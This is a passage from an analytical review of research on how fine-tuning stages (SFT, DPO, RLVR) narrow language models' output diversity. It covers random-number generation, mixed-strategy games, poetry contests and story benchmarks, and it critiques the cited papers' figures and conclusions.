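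Karouzos and colleagues suggest that after a narrow SFT stage, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model would write anyway, so DPO changes little. This is hard to reconcile with Think's preference data, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately paired answers from a strong model with answers from a very weak one. Think and Instruct also used different preference data, which alone could explain the gap between them. Training Think's SFT model on Instruct's pairs would help test this explanation, but Karouzos and colleagues had only the released checkpoints.

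DPO can reduce a model's variety without reducing what it can solve. Ettinger and colleagues report that Think's DPO model had lower entropy than its SFT model but solved more problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even when both had 32 attempts at each problem.

RLVR had small and opposite effects in Think and Instruct. A long run on a fixed set of problems can reduce variety more. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model on the same problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, the share of test problems it solved in a single attempt went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

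They attribute this to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries on average, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can barely improve the 256-attempt score, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, the 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The Olmo 3 recipe drops any problem on which all the sampled answers earn the same reward, including those the model always solves, which may be one reason Think didn't narrow further at this stage.

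The RL-Zero models lost little variety, scoring 93%, largely because they still behaved like the base model. They also improved much less than Think. They got 50% to 61% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model rated their stories about level with the base model's.

### What the Instruct line shows about SFT data

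Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. Think's SFT had cut diversity to 38% of the base level, a 62% loss, and Instruct's SFT raised it to 62%. The "−38" in the table is therefore Instruct's net loss over both rounds, and its being smaller than Think's loss doesn't by itself show that broader SFT data preserve more variety.

The next table follows the path that Instruct actually took, with the percentage of the base model's semantic diversity left after each step:

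| Task | Think's SFT | Instruct's SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 35 | 61 | 82 | 45 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 40 | 91 | 28 | 26 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 30 | 80 | 27 | 26 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 34 | 93 | 45 | 33 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 44 | 51 | 42 | 37 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 25 | 35 | 24 | 22 |
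| Difficult user requests (WildBench) | 48 | 39 | 36 | 35 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | 38 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

A second round of SFT can restore variety that the first removed, which is good evidence that the effect of SFT depends on the examples. But this doesn't show what Instruct's data would have done to the base model directly. The loss might have been smaller than 38%, since the model would not have had to recover from Think's data first. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery may partly come from retraining a model that had already lost variety.

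The recovery was also uneven: large for summaries, misconceptions and predicting program outputs, but small for stories and contested topics, where people are most likely to want variety. On WildBench and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the second round left the model less varied than the first had, although the paper describes Think's larger loss as uniform across all 15 tasks.

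Some of the restored variety was of little use. After its SFT round, Instruct's news summaries beat the reference summaries in only 20% of comparisons, compared with 48% for the base model's. DPO then raised this rate to 95%, while diversity fell from 80% to 27% of the base level. Much of this drop could be due to bad summaries disappearing. But on Reddit posts, DPO lowered diversity from 0.27 to 0.20 without improving quality.

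On CRUXEval, DPO cut semantic diversity by more than two-thirds while first-attempt accuracy stayed at about 32%, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 74% to 85%. Embedding distance is a poor guide here to whether a model will find the answer in repeated attempts.

The Think and Instruct lines finished with almost the same level of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how low it ends up. If so, better SFT data alone won't produce a more varied assistant, because preference tuning will remove the variety that SFT preserved. But the two lines aren't independent tests, since Instruct also went through Think's SFT stage. A line trained from the base model on data from many sources might end up more diverse.

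### Stories with more varied words and more similar content

As noted earlier, Think's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but less varied in meaning. The same is true of Instruct's, while the entailment-based score hardly changed:

| Measure | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical (EAD) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score, out of 16 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
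| Entailment-based (NLI) | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

On the entailment-based scale used here, a score of 1 means that sentences from different stories are unrelated, and a higher score means that they tend to contradict each other. Stories that share a plot can therefore still score near 1.

The base model's lexical score is probably so low because EAD is also lowered by repetition within a single answer, and base models often repeat themselves in long texts at low temperatures. At the base model's recommended settings, its lexical score on stories rose to 0.36. EAD can therefore rise after tuning because the model has stopped repeating itself within each story, even if its stories differ no more from each other.

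Karouzos and colleagues describe the collapse as semantic rather than lexical, and their results for open-ended prompts fit that description. But in math and code, Think's lexical diversity also fell, from 0.45 to 0.32 on GSM8K and from 0.57 to 0.46 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Lake and colleagues argued that tuning mostly removes useless answers, while Shypula and colleagues found that even the valid programs became more alike. Tasks whose answers can be checked make it possible to measure how much each effect contributes. Karouzos and colleagues computed the embedding distance among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones wherever a model had at least two. If tuning only removed errors, the second score would stay the same, so any drop in it means the correct answers became more alike.

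On IFEval, for example, the score over all answers fell by 0.195 from the base model to Instruct, and the score over correct answers fell by 0.178. Narrowing therefore accounts for 0.178/0.195, or 91% of the loss. The fourth column below repeats this calculation for each task from the paper's averages, and the last gives the share that the paper reports:

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Narrowing, from these averages | Narrowing, as reported |
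|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

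Most of the figures roughly agree, and small differences could come from how the researchers combined models or prompts. The exception is MBPP, where the averages imply that 62% of the loss comes from narrowing and 38% from removed errors, so the paper may have reported the wrong share.

The HumanEval result rests on little data. According to the paper's pass rates, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems, or about 23, at least once in 16 attempts. These were probably the easiest problems, and each may have only one natural solution. The tuned models solved nearly all 164, so the base and tuned models' scores for correct answers come from quite different sets of problems.

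In math, the size of the narrowing is clearer than its importance. The base model solved 95% of GSM8K problems at least once, so the comparison covers a similar set of problems. But embedding distance also changes with layout and phrasing. The drop from 0.135 to 0.074 could mean that the model uses fewer methods, or that it now sets out every solution in the same way, which would matter to few people. Jain and colleagues found that embedding distance agreed poorly with human judgements on this kind of question.

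The researchers also compared the structure of programs, using their syntax trees. Correct programs became more alike on MBPP, where the structural distance between them fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. The distance changed little on HumanEval, where it was 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 in Think.

No such split is possible for stories or contested topics, because no program can mark the answers as right or wrong. A judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's about 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably poor writing.

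### What a majority vote gains

One practical use of varied answers is to sample several and take the most common. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, from 56% to 80%. The RL-Zero models gained 22 to 26 points, while Think gained 0.4 points.

This comparison exaggerates the harm from lost variety. Think was already right 93% of the time, so voting could add at most 7 points, and a single answer from it is more reliable than a vote among the base model's answers. A fairer comparison uses models of equal accuracy. With its reasoning switched off, Think got about 49% of the algebra problems right, the same as the RL-Zero model trained on math. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for RL-Zero, whose correct answers were twice as varied.

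Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of correct answers, but that can't be the direct cause, because a vote counts only final results. Two different methods that both arrive at 42 add the same two votes as one method used twice. The benefit of voting depends on how a model's errors are distributed. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right on each attempt and its wrong answers are scattered, the correct result will almost always win a vote over 16 samples. If another model always gets the same half of the questions right and repeats one wrong answer to each of the others, voting leaves it at 50%. Varied correct answers may simply be common in models of the first type.

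On TruthfulQA, voting lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for the base model (10.0% to 8.6%), 1.7 for Think (8.6% to 6.9%) and 0.1 for Instruct. With 817 questions, 1.4 points is about 11 questions. The paper attributes the drop to tuned models converging confidently on the misconceptions that the questions are designed to test. The results show that voting can entrench a popular mistake, but they don't show that tuning made this worse, because the base model's accuracy fell nearly as much as Think's, and Instruct's barely changed.

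### Removing the reasoning text

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers are uniform because it reasons first and the reasoning always reaches the same answer. They started each reply with an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task and conclude that the loss lies in the model's weights and can't be undone when the model is used.

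Their results for math support this. On GSM8K, diversity was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, and on geometry it fell. Summaries are a different matter:

| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think without reasoning | Win rate, with → without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% → 13% |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% → 50% |
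| News (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% → 74% |

Diversity about doubled on all three tasks, and on Reddit posts it nearly reached the base model's level. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may be mostly errors. Story diversity rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.25, with little loss of quality. The paper's broad conclusion holds for most tasks, but the paper states it too strongly.

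The test also covers only one aspect of the format. The researchers removed the reasoning but kept the chat template, and Yun and colleagues found that removing the template made tuned models' outputs considerably more varied.

### Other temperatures, families and sizes

The low sampling temperature could have hidden some of the variety that tuning removed. To check this, Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model at its recommended temperature of 1.0, with a stricter top-p of 0.7. This raised its semantic diversity only slightly. The study's own settings gave scores 11% lower on average, which is too little to explain a loss of 62%. However, they did not repeat the test with the tuned models, and both settings cut off unlikely tokens.

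*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) avoids the cut-off by sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1.0. It sampled ten answers per prompt from each stage of OLMo 2 7B, a model from an earlier family by the same developers. Its diversity measure doesn't use embeddings. Instead, a separate base model is given the answers to a prompt in sequence, and diversity is high if the last answer is still hard to predict from the others. A coherence factor lowers the score of garbled text.

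On general instructions, the score fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the total drop. On prompts chosen to invite varied answers, it accounts for a little under two-thirds, and DPO for most of the rest. These results agree with the Olmo 3 results, despite using a different measure and a higher temperature. But the SFT step again includes the switch from plain text to a chat template, so these estimates probably overstate SFT's share.

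Both studies used models of about 7 billion parameters, and the loss may be greater in larger ones. Springer and colleagues found that larger base models wrote more varied stories, up to 72 billion parameters, while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several stories at once, made its stories more varied, but still less varied than the base model's. These were finished public models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of SFT from the effects of later stages.

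### SFT can move variety in either direction

Springer and colleagues also ran SFT themselves and found that outputs became less varied with more training examples and with a closer fit to those examples. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) tested SFT on several model families, including three that had no earlier post-training, and report that outputs generally became narrower. They attribute this to the model learning the common patterns in its examples while neglecting the rare ones, and to it forgetting some of what it learned in base training.

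Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that SFT can also correct a lack of variety. They compared the variety of a model's answers with that of people's answers, whereas most studies use the base model as the standard. Their *collision ratio* is the chance that two of the model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means human-level variety, a higher ratio means the model is too uniform, and a lower ratio means it is too varied.

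Four small, already instruction-tuned models were trained on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a multiple-choice question. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1. A small amount of training worsened its ratio to as much as 2.2, but more data brought it back. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model's ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

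The two Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied in structure than people's solutions to the same problems, while the two Gemma models wrote programs that were less varied. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 matches human variety, and training on human solutions moved all four models towards 1. A finished assistant can therefore be more varied than people on one task and less varied on another.

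Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's and the population's chances of a match can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the population's distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.04, the gap is at most 0.2. As SFT brings the model closer to the distribution behind its examples, the gap must eventually shrink to zero.

When a model is trained on few examples, random error tends to make its answers less varied. Suppose people split 50–50 between two answers, so two people agree half the time. If small samples lead one training run to a 60–40 split and another to 40–60, the average is still 50–50, but two answers from the same run match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. A model's starting point can outweigh this effect, which is why some models end up too varied.

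These results fit with those of Springer and colleagues if SFT mainly teaches a model the variety of its examples. More training would then bring the model's variety closer to that of its examples, which is high for thousands of people's survey answers and low for the output of one or two assistants. That would also explain Think's large loss of variety at SFT. The survey data were unusual, though, because they contained many people's answers to the same question, whereas Think's data had up to 16 answers to a prompt, mostly from one model.

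## Random numbers, games of chance and short poems

In most of the experiments described so far, fine-tuning may have reduced variety partly by removing errors or bad writing. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) uses tasks that call for unpredictable answers, so the removal of errors can't explain a loss of variety. Models generated random numbers, played games in which a predictable player loses, and competed in a poetry contest with human judges.

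They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and four tuned models built on each size: Tulu 3 after SFT, Tulu 3 after DPO, Tulu 3 after RLVR ("full Tulu") and Meta's Llama-Instruct.

### Single random integers

In the simplest test, West and Potts asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. They measured how uneven the answers were with the chi-squared statistic, summed over the eleven numbers:

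χ² = Σ (count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected count is about 136 for each number. A true random generator scores about 10 on average, because its counts vary by chance. A model that chose 7 for 20% of its answers and gave the other numbers equally often would score 216. A model that always chose 7 would score 15,000.

The base models' answers scored well above a true random number generator's for unevenness, and the tuned models' scores were at least roughly ten times higher than the base models'. The most common answer was 7, which people also tend to choose. It was already the most common answer from the base models, and tuning made it much more common. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. Among the tuned models, the SFT models were the least uneven. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, even among base models.

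One likely reason is that preference training is based on judgments of individual answers. An annotator who compares a 7 with a 4 can't tell which came from the more even distribution, so training can amplify a slight preference for 7.

Raising the temperature didn't make the 8B tuned models' random numbers as evenly distributed as the base model's. West and Potts raised it for each model until its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's, but much of the extra probability went to invalid tokens, as in the earlier temperature example.

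Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, repeated the test on 15 pairs of base and tuned models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. Ansari computed each integer's probability directly from the model, which removes sampling error, and measured *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. For integers from 1 to 30, the distance was greater in the tuned model in all 15 pairs. It rose from 0.11 to 0.62 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.14 to 0.97 in Gemma 3 4B, because the tuned Gemma model assigned more than 99.9% of the probability to 17.

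Tuning sometimes replaces the base model's favourite number instead of reinforcing it. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B favoured 17, with a probability of 18%, but the tuned version almost never chose it and gave 15 a probability of 99%. Tuned models also avoided round numbers, unlike base models. Between 1 and 100, the median base model chose multiples of 10 at 92% of the rate expected if every number were equally likely, while the median tuned model almost never chose them.

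These habits can affect real work. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) asked models to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four positions, and GPT-OSS-120B put 55% of the correct answers at C and under 5% at A. The language of the prompt also matters. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 chose integers nearly evenly when asked in English, but its choices were far less varied when asked in Chinese.

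### Sequences that avoid repeats

One result from West and Potts seems to favour tuning. When they asked for ten random integers at once, three of the four 70B tuned models produced more even totals than the base model:

| Size | Base | Tulu SFT | Tulu DPO | Full Tulu | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13.9 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 | 115.1 |
| 70B | 29.2 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 43.6 |

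But the tuned models produced each number about equally often by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, and about one sequence in 650 should have none. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a true random generator would, while every tuned model most often produced none.

This mistake improves a model's chi-squared score. If a model never repeated a number and left out one of the eleven at random each time, its expected score would be about 1, lower than the 10 expected from a truly random generator. But its tenth number would be easier to predict, because only two numbers would remain after the first nine, and a guess would be right half the time instead of one time in eleven.

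A similar pattern appears in newer models. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) asked models to choose between two options with equal probability ten times, showing them their earlier choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option. Fair coin tosses would produce an even split in about 12 of 48 sequences.

### The contribution of each stage

West and Potts changed the prompt format along with the weights, and so did Ansari, whose prompt for base models included two worked examples. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights. They calculated the tuned version's weights minus the base model's, and added this difference to the base model in steps. The change in weights was enough to make sampling worse. For Qwen2.5, the average distance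 from the requested distributions rose from 0.20 with none of the difference added to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125% of it.

Jang and colleagues also tested each stage of OLMo 2 on five targets, such as a fair coin and a 70–30 choice. The average distance from the target was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR, so SFT and DPO increased it by about the same amount. Preference tuning isn't necessary for the effect, since the distance also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a version of Mistral 7B whose public description mentions only SFT. On some single targets, tuning reduced the distance, as with Llama 3.1 8B on the 70–30 choice, where it fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

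Tuned models can fail to produce a requested distribution even when they interpret the request correctly. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the same distribution in a single answer, it gave the right percentages.

### Games against an opponent that knows the odds

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any fixed habit, for example by playing paper against someone who favours rock. The only safe plan is a *mixed strategy*, which picks moves at random with set probabilities, in this case one third each.

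West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program with access to the model's probabilities for its next move. The program played the move that beats the model's most likely one. If a model gives rock 50%, paper 30% and scissors 20%, the program plays paper, and the model loses 50% of the time and wins 20%, for a net score of −30. A model that gave each move one third would average 0.

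In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the likeliest. A model that hid at random would lose one round in seven, for a net score of 71.4. These are the net scores in both games:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
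| Tulu DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column, though its play was still noticeably non-random. In hide-and-seek, the program found the 70B base model in 25% of rounds and Llama-Instruct in 69%.

A model that stops after SFT usually plays better than one that also goes through the later stages. Whether SFT or DPO lowers the score more depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO lowered it more than SFT did. In hide-and-seek, SFT lowered it by 52 points at 8B and 45 at 70B, and DPO lowered it by another 32 and 36. RLVR changed the scores by about 5 points at most.

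The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show. The scores show the worst case, because a real opponent couldn't see a model's probabilities. Someone who saw only the moves would need many rounds to detect a small bias, but could soon exploit a model that nearly always makes the same move.

### Models that reason before answering

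The Llama 3.1 models, from 2024, answered without reasoning at length. Newer models can work out the right mixed strategy before they move, but *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that they often do so and then fail to carry it out.

Foster tested six models from 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a game in which two players each pick one of two actions. The first player earns more when the choices match, and the second earns more when they differ. Foster raised the first player's prize for matching on one action, called Top, to as much as eight times the base prize. The larger prize makes Top tempting, but favouring it is a mistake because an opponent who expects Top will pick the other action. The first player's safe strategy is to choose Top exactly half the time, whatever the prize, because the opponent then gains nothing by favouring either action.

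At the largest prize, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time when they reasoned first, compared with 96% for people in an earlier experiment. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies, and in all of them the model computed the correct mix and then argued for a single action. In a single game, if the opponent also plays the safe strategy, both actions have the same average payoff, so always choosing one is a disadvantage only if the opponent can predict it. An opponent who has played other copies of the same model may be able to predict it.

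Foster also removed the game and told the models what probabilities to use. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9 percentage points to 18, and the model chose the likelier option every time the probabilities were unequal. With a random-number tool, the average error fell to 3 points or less for all six models. In the game, though, some models often did not use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when the prize for Top was four or eight times the base prize.

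Reasoning can help if the model uses it to produce randomness. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and calculate their choice from it. For example, the character codes of "k7Qz" add up to 365, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If 0 means rock, 1 paper and 2 scissors, the model plays scissors. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B came close to a true random generator on most tests. Models using the method also played roughly to a draw against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs, although these programs saw only past moves. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often couldn't do the calculation.

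Ordinary reasoning helped much less on a broader test. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) sets 448 sampling tasks, such as drawing from a named distribution or predicting the output of a program that uses random numbers. A model passes a task if a lenient statistical test detects no difference between 100 of its answers and correct draws. A true generator passes every task. The best model passed 33% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%. On the text and code tasks, reasoning raised the pass rates of four models by 0 to 3.5 percentage points.

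We can't tell from most of these newer results what tuning did, because the studies didn't include base models. Abaskohi and colleagues compared three small base models with their tuned versions and reported a slight gain from tuning, but other tables in their paper imply a loss for at least two of the three. Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, passed 11.3% of the text and code tasks before tuning and 2.8% after.

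### The poetry contest

For random numbers, an even distribution is the correct answer. Poems have no such standard, so West and Potts used human judges. They asked the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and full Tulu for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Each topic had five poems from each model. Judges saw two poems at a time and chose the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred, with a separate contest for each question. The 12 contests had 60 comparisons each, or 720 in all. West and Potts ranked the poems with a variant of the Bradley-Terry model and counted which model wrote each winner:

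| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Full Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The originality result is probably not luck. If each model had an equal chance of winning, the base model would win all four contests only once in 81 tries. The pleasantness result is weaker, since a model with an equal chance would win none of the four about 20% of the time. But the base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, so most were not popular.

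The contest measured each model's best poem, not its average one. This favours a model with more variable output, because five varied poems are more likely to include an unusually good one. West and Potts chose this design because people usually judge art by its best examples. The design is more relevant to a poet looking for one good idea among many drafts than to someone who asks for a single poem.

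The similarity of the other poems in the contest may also have helped the base model. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep began with "Softly", and ten of the 15 poems on each topic came from tuned models, so a poem in any other style would stand out. The base model's winning poem about sleep sounds like nineteenth-century verse and uses "thy", so judges may have rewarded an unusual style more than a new idea.

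People also disagree about what originality is. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), raters gave the same originality score only 22% of the time, and they tended to rate clearer poems as more original (a correlation of 0.68). Choosing between two poems is easier than giving a score, but each poem in the contest appeared in only eight comparisons per question, so the rankings are rough.

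Across the four topics, the poems' preference ranks had an average correlation of −0.08 with their originality ranks and 0.34 with their pleasantness ranks. With so few poems, chance alone would typically produce an average of about 0.13 in either direction, so the originality figure is indistinguishable from zero, but the link between pleasantness and preference is probably real. That link may be stronger than the figure suggests, because rough rankings weaken correlations.

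If the judgements used in training resemble these, preference tuning rewards poems for being pleasant but not for being original. The contest can't confirm this, because its judges didn't help train the models, and the annotators who supply training data compare many kinds of answer besides poems.

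## Stories, ideas and the variety of human views

People who complain that tuned models are uncreative conflate three losses. A tuned model may write nearly the same story every time it gets the same prompt. Its best story may be less original than the base model's best. Its answers may also reflect a narrower range of human views. A model can have one of these problems without the others, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

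What a study compares also matters. Some studies compare a model with an earlier stage of its own training. Others compare finished assistants with people or with each other, which can show that assistants repeat themselves but not that tuning is the cause.

### Repeated answers from finished assistants

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave twenty assistants each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and counted the different answers. The benchmark has 100 prompts that the researchers wrote, such as "Tell me a riddle", and 1,000 from ChatGPT users. Two answers count as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story that repeats a plot with new character names does not count as different. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them.

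They also computed a utility score out of 10. A new answer scores its quality rating, and a repeat scores zero. Each answer in the sequence counts for 20% less than the one before, because a user may stop asking for more.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
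| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility was barely above 2.24, the score a model would get by writing one perfect answer and repeating it nine times. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers, but its utility was still low because many of them were poor.

The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs (an appendix gives 71%). If it wrongly judged one in ten pairs of different answers to be the same, ten different answers would count as only about seven. Errors of that size would make the most varied models look less varied than they are, but they can hardly explain scores near 2.

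Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 curated prompts, and their answers varied more than those of the three leading assistants tested on the same prompts. They named eight different cars when asked for the best one to buy in 2023, while GPT-4o kept recommending the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. But one person asked the same question eight times would probably repeat one car too. A group of people is the right standard for one model if millions of users consult it, though it is too strict if each of them only wants a consistent adviser.

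Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models in a family often repeat themselves more, but they tested no base models, so their results can't show that tuning caused this pattern or the repetition itself. In Springer and colleagues' comparison, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones, which suggests that post-training rather than size alone is responsible.

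### Similar answers from different models

Asking several assistants instead of one may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions from real users to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers to each question from every model. Among the 25 models they report in detail, a model's answers to the same question had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page.

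It is hard to say how bad a similarity of 0.8 is. Answers to unrelated questions score only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues say the lower range is only a reference for the scale.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured a stricter reference, using answers from 43 of the original models. They took pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, the figure was 61%. So answers do converge, but much less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests. (The ratio of two or three to one is rough,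 because the 61% seems to count averages per question rather than single pairs.)

The best-known example in the original study is a prompt for a metaphor about time, to which the answers appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what time was compared to in 2,150 of the original answers. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, while the rest used many rarer comparisons. The answers therefore formed one main cluster rather than two, which hardly suggests that the models were more inventive. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on newer models, which made it an unusually favourable choice for showing uniformity.

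Neither team had human answers to compare with. People have long compared time to a river, so a crowd of people might favour that metaphor heavily too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment and contamination with other models' outputs as possible causes, without settling on one. One of their side results shows how preference tuning could contribute. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less well with people when the answers were about equally good. Because tuning amplifies small reward gaps, it can suppress an answer that people like as much as another if the reward model scores it slightly lower.

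### Stories at each stage of training

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one model, OLMo 32B, from its base version through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They cut off human stories after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of the text and had each version write five continuations. The stories came from the *New Yorker* (3,023), a writing workshop (230) and a free publishing site (100). They also used the human endings as a standard of comparison.

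The researchers measured variety of style with embeddings designed to ignore content. On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's continuations varied 6.0 times as much from story to story as the human endings did. The ratio fell to 0.84 after SFT and 0.49 after DPO. The final model's variety was thus over 90% lower than the base model's but only about half lower than that of the human endings, because much of the base model's range lay beyond anything in the magazine.

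The five continuations of a single opening also became more alike. Their variance fell to 83% of the base level after SFT and to about 40% after DPO and RLVR. The prompt format changed between base and SFT but not between SFT and DPO, so preference tuning itself removed about half of the variance left after SFT. Together with the smaller losses that DPO caused in Olmo 3's stories, this makes the loss of distinct stories from one prompt the best supported of the three losses. How much preference tuning adds to the loss from SFT still depends on the model and the measure.

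Some of the answers lost in preference fine-tuning were probably worth keeping. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) train on additional valid answers from the base model, although the tuned model rewrites them first.

Li and colleagues also classified the emotion of each sentence. These are approximate shares for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Sentences showing | Human endings | Base model | After RLVR |
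|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral feeling | 29% | 13% | 45% |

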